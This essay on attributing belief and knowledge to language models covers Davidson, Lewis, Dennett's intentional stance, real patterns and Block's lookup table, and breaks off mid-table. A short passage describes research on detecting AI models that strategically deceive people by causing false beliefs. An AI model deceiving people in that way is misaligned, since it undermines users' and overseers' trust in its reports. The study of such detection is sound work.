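# Attributing belief and knowledge to language models: interpretivism and its alternatives

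## Belief, knowledge and what can be observed in a language model

Whether a language model can believe or know anything is a question in the philosophy of mind that arises from how people ordinarily talk. A coding assistant, for example, is a language model (a program that continues text) connected to software that runs the commands it writes. Suppose a programmer asks one to lengthen a timeout in a settings file. The project's notes, which the assistant receives with the request, list the file under a folder named src. The assistant writes a command to open the file there, without first searching the disk. The command fails because a colleague moved the file that morning. The assistant then searches the disk and edits the file in its new location. "It believed the file was in src," the programmer remarks, which explains both where the assistant first looked and why it searched the disk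 after the error.

The remark makes sense, but it may not be true. It may be true just because it sums up the commands so well. Its truth may instead require a state inside the program that represents the file's location and guides what the program does. Or the remark may be false, a convenient figure of speech, because only something with a mind believes anything. Choosing among these views requires knowing what belief is, how a language model works, and which facts about the model could bear on the question.

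### Belief, desire, credence and knowledge

The object of a belief is a proposition, something that can be true or false and that a sentence can express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in two languages (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). A propositional attitude is a state, such as belief, desire or knowledge, that has a proposition as its object. If one person hopes that the file is in src, another fears it and a third doubts it, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. To believe a proposition is, roughly, to take it to be true. In this usage, the word does not suggest faith, hesitation or long reflection, and people's beliefs include obvious ones, such as that they have heads.

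The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts most propositional attitudes into a belief-like group, which includes suspecting and expecting, and a desire-like group, which includes wishing and hoping. Philosophers commonly separate belief from desire by direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, so a person with a false belief has made a mistake, whereas a person with an unfulfilled desire has not. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives a practical reason to distinguish the two in machines. He observes that a system that believes a war has begun differs greatly from one that has a war as its goal, though both states concern the same proposition.

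Belief and desire produce action jointly. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep water off. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a believer typically acts in ways that would satisfy its desires if the belief were true, and also takes the belief for granted in further reasoning.

Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. The standard interpretation uses bets. A person's credence in a proposition is the most they would pay, or on some versions should pay, for a ticket worth one dollar if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for such a bet that it is open, so their credence that it is open is 0.75. High credence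 may not amount to belief. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open. The same person can believe that their son is at school, even though their credence in that is lower.

Knowledge requires truth. The programmer can say that the assistant believed the file was in src, but not that it knew this, because the file was no longer there. On the traditional view, knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier criticised that analysis in 1963, and some philosophers doubt even that knowing requires believing, but only the truth requirement matters here.

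The distinction between standing and occurrent attitudes cuts across all of these. People go on believing that Paris is the capital of France while they sleep. This belief is standing, or dispositional, because it is inactive most of the time but suitable circumstances can activate it. When the thought comes to mind, the attitude is active, or occurrent. Standing beliefs are also very numerous. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody supposes that each of these beliefs is stored separately in memory. Many philosophers count such a belief as implicit, meaning that the believer can quickly derive it from an explicit belief.

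### How a language model works

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which combines and transforms them. The weights are numbers that determine how each layer does this. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the intermediate results, which depend on the text being processed. Together, the weights and activations make up the model's internals, as distinct from its input and output text.

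At the last layer the program computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p(i) is the probability that token i comes next, and T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high T spreads it out. The program then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. Two runs on the same request can therefore differ, with one opening src at once and the other searching first. So a model's behaviour includes what it would produce, and how often, as well as what it did produce on one occasion.

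The model can take in only a limited stretch of text at a time, called its context window. The coding assistant's context window contains the developer's instructions, the project's notes, the programmer's request, the assistant's own earlier output and any error messages. Anything else that shapes the next token comes from the weights.

A language model's next-token probabilities are probabilities of words, not credences in what the words say. After "In the nursery tale, the moon is made of", a good model gives "cheese" a high probability, but nobody would conclude that it has a high credence that the moon is made of cheese. The probability may reflect the model's information about the world, about how people write, or about the kind of document it is continuing. Chalmers raises the related question of whether a language model's attitudes would be mainly about words or also about the world.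 He calls the question tricky, but thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world.

Training usually has two stages. In the first, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a large body of text. The resulting model can continue a manual, an argument or a series of false statements equally fluently. In the second, they fine-tune it on sample conversations and by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if human raters or automatic checks score them highly. This produces the helpful assistant, a character that the model simulates in conversation. Some critics argue that a system trained to predict words does not value truth and so has no beliefs. Chalmers replies that fine-tuning rewards true answers, and that even the best possible word prediction may require generally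 true beliefs about the world. This reply has some force, but rewarding a model for true answers rewards it for believing them only indirectly, if at all.

Chalmers also suggests that standing attitudes would lie in the network's weights and active ones in its activations. This works well for the capital of France, which the model can supply in any conversation, but less well for the location of the settings file, because the weights contain nothing about this programmer's disk. The location comes from a line in the project's notes, which stays available in the context window through long stretches when the assistant is working on something else. If the assistant has a standing belief about the file, that belief depends on both the weights and the stored text, and it is lost when the text is removed.

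### Radical interpretation

In the early 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how anyone could derive a person's beliefs and desires from facts described without mentioning such attitudes. Davidson called this task radical interpretation. His interpreter meets a speaker of a wholly unfamiliar language and knows nothing in advance about what the speaker believes or means. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) requires that someone who does not understand the language be able to verify the interpreter's finished theory.

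The interpreter's evidence consists of observations such as a speaker holding "Es regnet" true at a time when it is raining nearby. This evidence alone doesn't separate meaning from belief, since people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson starts with a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is a rational agent with beliefs broadly like the interpreter's own. The interpreter then takes "Es regnet" to mean that it is raining, and revises this hypothesis after considering more sentences.

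Several interpretations may fit the evidence equally well. If a speaker applies "blue" to emeralds, the interpreter can suppose that the speaker uses "blue" to mean green, or that the speaker means blue and has a false belief about the color of emeralds. Davidson thought no fact determines which is correct. He compared the two interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without making the temperature any less real.

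Unlike Davidson's interpreter, an interpreter of a language model starts with output in English or another familiar language, so the words seem easy to interpret, at least if the model means by them what we do. But Davidson could assume that his speaker held some sentences true. An interpreter of a model can't take this as evidence, because the model produces sentences in stories, in role-play and in imitation of people who are wrong. Which of these sentences it holds true, if any, is already a question about its attitudes.

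In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) starts from a larger set of facts. He imagines that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system and must "solve for the rest", meaning his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. The physical facts include Karl's movements, the particles that compose him, his whole physical history, and what would have happened had things been different. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and was not proposing a method of investigation. He presupposed that the physical facts do determine the mental ones, so two Karls alike in every physical respect, including their history, could not differ in what they believe.

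Six principles constrain the solution, and Lewis drew them all from common sense.

- Charity: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, given his evidence and training, and this includes the errors that we would have made in his place.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: his attitudes should include those of someone who takes part in a convention of speaking the truth in his language.
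- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason to deceive.
- The triangle principle: his attitudes should come out the same in his language as in ours.

Lewis cast rationalization in terms of expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that editing the settings file is worth 1 to the assistant, that searching for it always succeeds but lowers the utility by 0.2, and that opening the wrong folder is worth 0. If p is the assistant's credence that the file is in src, opening src at once has an expected utility of p, and searching first has an expected utility of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The assistant opened src at once, so rationalization requires p to be at least 0.8. If searching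 lowered the utility by only 0.05, the same command would require p to be at least 0.95. And if the assistant had wanted the command to fail, it could have issued the same command with a credence near zero. Several combinations of beliefs and desires therefore fit the behaviour, and charity has to narrow the choice. Charity favours the high credence here, because the notes gave the old location and a person who relied on them would have made the same mistake.

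Lewis gives his interpreter the mass and charge of every particle in Karl, but none of the six principles refers to what lies between Karl's evidence and his behaviour. He also barred scientific findings that go beyond common sense from the constraints, on the ground that they would change the subject. The interpreter therefore has access to Karl's internals but no rule for using them. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, came closer to providing one. There the interpreter looks for the scheme that best assigns attitudes to physical states across a whole kind of creature, and an individual's attitudes are whatever that scheme assigns to its states. Lewis compared this to a pocket calculator. If a hardware state counts as storing a number in register 17 in a given model of calculator generally, it counts as storing the number even in a defective one where the state no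 longer does its usual job. It is far from obvious which kind a language model belongs to. The candidates include copies with the same weights, all models of similar design, and perhaps everything that uses language.

Chalmers distinguishes the two programmes by whether they start from behavioural or physical facts, and adds a third programme for machines, computational interpretation. It starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment, and works out the network's attitudes from them. Nobody could collect all the physical facts about a living person that Lewis's programme starts from. Researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a network, but they have no agreed theory of which of those facts make something a belief.

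### What might fix the attitudes

The central question is then whether a model's behaviour, its internals, or both together determine its attitudes, or whether something else is also needed. Philosophers have proposed at least three additional factors.

On Davidson's own view, whether something has thoughts depends on its past and on a world that speaker and interpreter share, as well as on its behaviour in a narrow sense. He imagined that lightning in a swamp turns a dead tree into an exact replica of him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* relates the case, this Swampman behaves just as Davidson did, but Davidson denied that it has thoughts, because it has no history of causal contact with the things its words are supposed to be about.

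What a model believes may also depend on its present environment. Two copies of the coding assistant, with identical weights and identical text in their context windows, may be running on two companies' machines, so that each copy's command concerns a different file. If the copies have beliefs, they believe the same thing in one sense and different things, about different files, in another. In his 1983 postscripts, Lewis adopts the first sense for purposes of psychology, holding that the belief that governs behaviour is "in the head". That choice makes the model's internals more informative about its beliefs, but it leaves out the particular file that the programmer's remark was partly about.

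The third is consciousness. Some philosophers consider it characteristic of belief that the believer is disposed to feel surprise, as well as show it, on finding out they were wrong. The assistant's search after the error message resembles a show of surprise. A full record of its outputs, weights and activations may not settle whether anything in it corresponds to the feeling.

The main positions differ over which of these facts matter. Interpretivism holds that a system believes a proposition if treating it as believing the proposition makes sense of its behaviour and predicts it well. Its best-known form is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the method of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Thinner behavioural accounts also rely on predictive success but draw weaker conclusions from it, for instance by defining a technical notion that resembles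 belief but does not require consciousness. Representationalism requires an internal state that represents the proposition and plays the role of belief in the system, so on this view the programmer's remark could be false even if it predicted every command. Neutral description drops psychological vocabulary and reports what information the system carries and how that information affects its output. Denial holds that the remark is literally false because the model lacks something that belief requires. Chalmers mentions consciousness, free will, concepts and understanding as candidates.

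## Interpretivism and the case for it

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that having a belief is like having a virus in some ways and like having style in others. Whether someone has a virus is a fact about the inside of their body, which a doctor can guess from the symptoms and settle with a test, whereas whether they have style is a matter of interpretation and may depend on what the person asking cares about. In Dennett's view, what a system believes is an objective fact, but only someone who uses a particular method of prediction can discern it, and only the method's success can confirm it.

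### The three stances

The method is the intentional stance. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) had already examined systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. *True Believers* compares this method with two others. Taking the physical stance means working out what a system is made of and what is acting on it, then applying the laws of physics. A cook does a modest version of this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Taking the design stance means assuming that the system has a certain design and will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock breaks or someone fills it with liquid helium, that prediction fails and the predictor has to use the physical stance instead.

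All three stances apply to the coding assistant that looked for a settings file in src. The physical stance would require tracing the currents in the chips, which nobody could do in practice. The design stance lets us predict that the assistant will lose the project's notes once they no longer fit in its context window. It helps less in predicting where the assistant will look for the file, because developers train a model to produce suitable output without writing the rules by which it does so. A programmer who takes the intentional stance and thinks "it believes the file is in src" can immediately predict that the assistant will look there.

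### Applying the intentional stance step by step

The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. For Dennett, this means starting from the ideal of an agent that believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, then lowering the standard where the system falls short. In practice, the predictor needs only the implications that bear on the task. For example, if the assistant believes that the file gives times in seconds and that the programmer wants two minutes, it should write 120.

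Next the predictor assigns the beliefs that the system ought to have. Dennett's working rule is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. The assistant should therefore believe that the notes list the file under src and, from its training, that a certain command opens files. It need not have a belief about how many vowels the notes contain. A false belief requires a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, the assistant wrongly believes that the file is in src because it correctly believes that the notes list it there and that such notes are usually accurate. Dennett infers that believers mostly believe truths, and guesses that his rule would cover more than nine-tenths of a person's beliefs if we could count them.

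The predictor attributes desires by the same principle. People ought to want survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, so the predictor attributes these desires to them without further evidence. There is no such list for a coding assistant, so the predictor has to rely on the assistant's purpose, which the developer's instructions and the programmer's request make fairly clear. The assistant should want to lengthen the timeout, to find the file as a means to that, and to leave the other settings alone.

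Finally, the predictor works out what an agent with these beliefs and desires would do. The assistant will open src, search the disk when that fails, edit the file where it finds it, and go straight to the new location if the programmer asks for another change. This prediction does not specify the exact command, because several commands open a file. In chess, too, the intentional stance seldom identifies a single move but can usually rule out about 90 percent of the legal ones. Dennett counts this coarseness as a strength, because a predictor who can ignore details can base each prediction on the one before in a way that no practical extension of physics would allow.

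### From successful prediction to belief

The intentional stance appears to work on almost anything, even a lectern. We can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett does not count the lectern as a believer, because this interpretation gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. We knew that it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

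This reply seems to make belief depend on who is doing the predicting. An engineer can understand a thermostat without attributing desires to it, and Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that humans would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They could calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and would not need to regard anyone there as a believer. Dennett admits that he sometimes wrote as if belief were relative to the observer in this way, but he rejects the idea. His Martians can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. Unless they also see that countless other movements by other people would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed something real. Likewise, a researcher who calculated every activation in the coding assistant could predict each token of its command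 and still not notice that a dozen other commands would have worked equally well, and that all of them depended on one line in the notes. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but their choice does not affect whether it would succeed.

Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, to believe a proposition is to be a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief.

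Dennett argues that this definition severely constrains what can be inside the system. A simple thermostat has a state that we might call the belief that the room is too cold. If we connect the same device to a water tank, that state is about the water level instead. We could also give the thermostat the ability to recognise shivering people, hear complaints, infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and shop around for fuel. Each addition requires more complex machinery and makes it harder to move the device to another job without the device detecting the change. Eventually there is only one practical way to interpret its states, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. On this reasoning, the case for attributing beliefs about files is stronger for a coding assistant that can inspect the disk, read error messages and run tests than for a program that only continues text.

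An interpretivist can hold a weaker view than Dennett's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, distinguish the two views using the philosopher William Child's terms. Constitutive interpretivism, which is Dennett's view, holds that having a belief consists in behaving in a way that is suitably interpretable in terms of that belief. Non-constitutive interpretivism holds only that having the belief and being interpretable in that way always occur together. Similarly, a triangle has three equal sides whenever it has three equal angles, but having equal sides is not the same thing as having equal angles. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on the weaker view because it is enough to show that a language model has beliefs.

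Child also distinguishes pure interpretivism, on which being interpretable is sufficient for belief, from supplemented interpretivism, on which it is sufficient only if certain background conditions hold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read Dennett as adding the condition that ascribing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. "Better" here has to mean something like "more economically", because a physical explanation would in principle always be more accurate. Another interpretivist might require the right causal history, as Davidson did when he denied that Swampman has thoughts. For the coding assistant, pure interpretivism requires only that the interpretation fit its behaviour well. Dennett's condition requires comparing that interpretation with the best explanations from the other stances, and a condition about history would make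 the assistant's training relevant.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists accept because they are useful. He contrasts these with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. His view differs from fictionalism about belief, which holds that belief talk is useful but false.

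Dennett borrows an idea from the mathematics of randomness to explain what makes a pattern real. A series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full listing. Otherwise it contains a real pattern, even if no one ever thinks of the shorter description.

Suppose that a string of 10,000 bits consists of ten 1s, then ten 0s, then ten 1s and so on, except that 100 bits at random places are wrong. Sending the string in full takes 10,000 bits. The alternative is to send the rule, which might take 100 bits, followed by a list of the errors. Each error's position is a number up to 10,000. Since 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384, it takes 14 bits to specify one, so the description costs

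100 + (100 × 14) = 1,500 bits

and saves 85 percent. With more than about 700 errors, this kind of description is longer than the string itself.

But the pattern has not disappeared at that point, because there are shorter descriptions. The sender can number all the ways in which k errors could be distributed over the 10,000 places and send only the number of the actual distribution. If p is the proportion of wrong bits, this takes approximately 10,000 × H(p) bits, where

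H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Wrong bits | Bits needed to list every position | Bits needed to number the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 1,400 | about 800 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 14,000 | about 4,700 |
| 2,500 (25%) | 35,000 | about 8,100 |
| 5,000 (50%) | 70,000 | about 10,000 |

The rule adds its 100 bits to each of these figures. More noise therefore reduces the saving, and at 50 percent there is none, because the rule predicts each bit no better than a coin toss. Dennett's own examples need the more efficient code. He prints pictures of 900 dots and says that one with 25 percent noise still contains a pattern of black and white bars. Listing its 225 or so errors separately would take about 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed for the whole picture, but numbering their distribution takes only about 730.

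In the case of belief, the interpretation corresponds to the rule, and the times the system departs from it are the errors. If the coding assistant acts on its supposed beliefs nine times out of ten, the interpretation describes a pattern in its behaviour despite the failures, but if those beliefs predict its choices no better than chance, there is no pattern for them to describe. This is more an analogy than a measurement, since the length of "it believes the file is in src" as a description depends on how much the hearer already knows about how believers behave.

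Dennett's other example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. A single rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. With enough cells, one can build a working computer on the grid and have it play chess. Finding its next move by applying only the rule would mean calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. But someone who recognised that it was playing chess could work out the best move in their head, and that would usually be the move it made. The chess-playing pattern exists even though nothing on the grid is hidden and the physical stance predicts every state perfectly. Similarly, a higher-level description of a language model can be true even when we have full access to its weights and activations.

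Dennett calls his position mild realism. Jerry Fodor's realism is stronger: he held that beliefs are sentences written in the brain in an inner language. For Fodor, the pattern in people's behaviour is real only if a purer version of it exists inside them. Dennett answers that the pattern could instead be the combined effect of many small causes, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics although those principles are not written anywhere in the bird. He also suspects that language makes beliefs look sharper than they are, because a speaker has to choose definite words. This concern applies especially to a system whose behaviour consists of words. Interpretivism therefore does not predict that a search of the assistant's activations will find a separate item meaning "the file is in src", though it is compatible with finding one.

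A drawback of mild realism is that it can leave a person's beliefs indeterminate. Two interpreters may both describe the same person economically yet disagree about what that person will do at some crucial moment, with each sometimes right where the other is wrong. Davidson compared rival interpretations to two temperature scales, which never disagree in substance. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can disagree in substance, and that there may still be no further fact about which gives the person's real beliefs.

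### Interpretivists on language models

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the most direct argument that some existing systems have beliefs. They discuss language agents, in which a program supplies a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. Their main example comes from Park and colleagues, who in 2023 put a group of these agents, running on GPT-3.5, in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps a written record of its observations, uses the model to select the memories that matter and draw general conclusions from them, and plans its day accordingly. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little would unify these conversations or explain why the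 party gradually took shape. An interpretivist should therefore accept that the agent wanted to hold a party and had beliefs about how to do so. They conclude that every viable form of interpretivism attributes beliefs and desires to language agents, and that many forms attribute them to simpler systems too.

The agent's design offers a rival explanation of the invitations, but predicting them from the design still requires the intentional stance. The goal was a sentence in the agent's description, and the program passed it to the model when it was time to plan. Someone who knew this might expect invitations without mentioning desires. But from the design alone, they could predict only that the model would continue the text suitably. To work out which continuation is suitable, they would have to take the intentional stance and ask what someone planning a party would do next. The party is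 therefore stronger evidence than a single fluent answer in a chat, though it supports only the conditional conclusion that the agent has beliefs if interpretivism is true.

Interpretivism can also be used to explain how a name coined by a language model refers to something. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the idea that language models only pass on meaning that people have created, as photocopiers and printing presses do. They then raise the problem of novel reference. If a model coins a name for something nobody has named before, no earlier human use of the name can explain what it refers to. An interpretivist can answer that the model has beliefs about the thing and intends the name to refer to it.

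Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues at Leiden University draw a more cautious conclusion from Dennett's work. In *Large Language Models* (2023), they point out that nobody can observe another person's mental states either. We attribute them because doing so lets us ignore the underlying complexity and predict what people will do. Saying that a model "knows" or "confuses" something can have the same benefits, such as helping a user explain an error or decide what to type next. For other tasks, such as landing a rover on Mars, a physical model is more useful than a mental one. In their view, whether to attribute mental states to a language model depends on the value of doing so for a given community, not on whether the model actually has them. Scientists may reasonably decline if such talk fits badly with their other theories. This position is weaker than Dennett's because it justifies only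 a way of speaking, whereas Dennett thinks the success of the strategy makes the attributions true.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, adopted interpretivism in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* because they wanted labelled examples of models that strategically deceive people, meaning that they try to cause false beliefs in order to achieve something. Labelling such examples requires claims about what the model believes and wants. The researchers therefore count a system as believing something insofar as treating it as an agent with that belief yields good predictions. They chose this definition partly because it is more liberal than representationalism. They say an explicit internal representation might be enough for belief but is not necessary.

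Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so an observer who knows two of the three can usually make a reasonable guess at the third. An observer of animals can assume that they want to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then infer their beliefs from their actions. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. In a pure conversation, there is also no clear difference between what the model says and what it does, so there may be no action to check a doubtful assertion against. Smith and colleagues suggest that software agents may be easier to interpret because they act as well as speak. They accept interpretivism but conclude that, in the worst case, the beliefs of current models may be underdetermined.

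### What the view offers

Interpretivists can apply their definition now, before anyone knows how a model stores information, because they can start with what the system does. Representationalists must first find the right internal state and show that it functions as a belief. Research on internals is still useful to interpretivists, since a probe might predict the assistant's next move better than its past behaviour does, which would give them reason to revise their interpretation.

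Interpretivism also lets people discuss a model's beliefs without first deciding whether it is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support this with the example of an advanced alien species that makes contact with us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they felt anything. The example is persuasive about what we would say, but it will not convince a philosopher who thinks that believing something includes being disposed to feel surprise when it turns out to be false. Someone with that doubt can keep the interpretivist's definition and use Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" for whatever satisfies it.

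Attributions of this kind can fail a test. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe falsely that it needs to go out, or it may merely have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. The programmer can run similar tests on the coding assistant. If the notes had listed another folder, the assistant should have opened that one first. If someone asks it to copy the file or describe how the project is organised, the same belief should guide what it does, despite the different goal. If it opens src to edit the file but gives another location when asked where the file is, that would count against the simple interpretation.

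Interpretivism applies the same standard to people, animals and machines. Dennett uses the intentional strategy on clams as well as chess computers, and he attributes much less to a clam than to a person because predicting a clam takes much less. Someone who denies that a language model has beliefs must then either identify a relevant difference in what the model does or defend a further condition on belief and apply it to humans too.

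## Objections to interpretivism and the replies

Some critics of interpretivism propose a further condition on belief, and others argue that language models fail even the interpretivist's test. The most familiar objection is that the test is too easy, because very simple machines pass it.

### Thermostats and chess computers

We can predict when a thermostat will switch on the heating by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder than that. The objection then runs as follows:

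1. If interpretivism is true, anything whose behaviour we can predict well by attributing beliefs and desires has beliefs and desires.
2. We can predict thermostats and chess computers well in this way.
3. Thermostats and chess computers have no beliefs or desires.
4. Therefore interpretivism is false.

Interpretivists can reply that the attribution must also do better than other descriptions of the same system. Lederman and Mahowald compare explanations by how accurate their predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances they cover, and how easily we can derive those predictions. The lectern's supposed desire covers only the behaviour we chose it to fit. By contrast, a person's desire for coffee lets us predict that they will stop after several cups and may want another tomorrow.

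The thermostat fails this comparison because the rule "it switches on below 20 degrees" predicts everything it does and is at least as easy to use. Lederman and Mahowald reach the same conclusion about ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966. ELIZA works from a table of stock responses, and a person who knows this can predict its mistakes as well as its successes, though someone who talked to it for an hour might decide that it had beliefs.

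Chess computers are harder to exclude. Hardly anyone can predict a strong program's moves by working through its code, but it often helps to suppose that the program has noticed a threat to its queen. Dennett accepts that chess computers have beliefs, and thinks a general theory is worth a few counterintuitive results. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin 2026) makes this easier to accept by treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, which might include how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much feeling accompanies it. Even some human states are borderline. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet they don't try to find out who did it or why, and some philosophers place the delusion halfway between belief and imagination. A chess computer's states would score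 low because they concern only the game. A language model's states cover nearly every subject people write about, and in a software agent they also guide the agent's actions.

The graded view removes the absurdity, but it differs somewhat from the theory the objection was raised against. Someone has to choose the dimensions and decide how much each one counts, and these choices can't be settled by predictive success alone. For example, a system could be perfectly predictable and feel nothing, so an interpretivist has no obvious reason to include feeling as a dimension.

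It is also unclear which other descriptions count in the comparison. If an engineer discovered a short formula for the chess computer's moves, the formula would be a better description than the attribution of beliefs, even though the machine had not changed. An interpretivist can say that the machine never had beliefs and that we were mistaken, as the person talking to ELIZA was. But then we cannot be sure that the coding assistant has beliefs until we are sure that no simpler description of it exists.

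### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block objects by imagining a machine that behaves as well as a person. Its programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The judge seems to have an intelligent partner, but Block compares the machine's intelligence to a toaster's because it only retrieves lines that the programmers thought of.

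Block's argument can be applied to belief. If belief consists in being interpretable, then two systems with the same behavioral dispositions must have the same beliefs. Block's machine could have all the conversational dispositions of someone who believes that Paris is in France. But according to the argument, the machine believes nothing about Paris, so belief must also require the right kind of processing.

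One can imagine a similar table for a language model, with a row for every possible string of tokens and the model's next-token probabilities in each row. Given the same random numbers, the table would produce exactly the same text as the model.

Nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different inputs that are exactly 20 tokens long, or roughly 15 words, is

50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93

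or about 10^94. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms, so every atom would have to store about 10^14 rows. Block's programmers could leave out the nonsense, but that doesn't help for long. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^20 sensible strings of 20 tokens and 10^1,000 sensible strings of 1,000 tokens, which is about two pages of text. A real model has far too few weights to store a separate answer for each of these. It can respond sensibly to so many inputs only by exploiting what they have in common. If a system that could actually exist behaves sensibly across a wide range of new inputs, we therefore have good evidence that it is doing more than looking up answers.

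Whether this answers Block depends on what the interpretivist is claiming. If the claim is only that belief and interpretability go together in every physically possible system, a physically impossible machine is not a counterexample. But Dennett's claim is about what belief consists in. A counterexample to that kind of claim only has to be coherent, and Block claimed only that his machine was coherent.

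Requiring the attribution to beat a simpler description does not help here either. ELIZA's table is short enough that someone could use it to predict ELIZA's replies, but "it looks up the next line" does not help anyone predict what Block's machine will say without the whole table. Anyone who talked to the machine would therefore do best to treat it as a person with beliefs. Interpretivists can accept that the table has beliefs, on the ground that the pattern in its conversation is as real as the pattern in ours. Or they can say that the beliefs belong to the programmers, who chose every line. This second reply is plausible, but it makes the machine's history relevant, so behaviour alone is no longer sufficient for belief.

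Real models raise a smaller version of this problem, because they may have memorised answers to familiar questions. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments against machine mentality that rely on this possibility. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the student has probably memorised the answers. Models have shown a similar pattern with a well-known riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the father's injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models still gave this answer when users changed the riddle so that the mother died.

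Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures should lower our confidence that a model has the ability in question, but they think a few isolated failures prove little. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although the ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. Models that miscounted the letters in "strawberry" had received the word in chunks of several letters, so their mistake was more a failure to detect the letters than a failure to count. This defence is fair, but it requires knowing why a model gave a particular wrong answer, and that takes some information about what happens inside the model.

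### Two interpretations of the same choices

If two interpretations fit all of a system's behaviour equally well but differ on whether it has a particular belief, then either there is no fact about whether it has that belief, or something other than behaviour determines whether it does. The first option is hard to accept for ordinary beliefs, and accepting the second seems to mean abandoning interpretivism.

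For example, suppose the coding assistant has to fix a bug that is in either the parser, which reads the settings file, or the display code, which shows the settings on the screen. It has time to inspect only one of them. If it picks the right one, it fixes the bug; otherwise it achieves nothing. The assistant could also ask the programmer to find the bug, which always works but takes so long that the result is worth only half as much.

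| | Thinks the parser is the likelier place | Cares more about parser bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the bug is in the parser | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Credence that it is in the display code | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Utility of fixing a parser bug | 1 | 1.6 |
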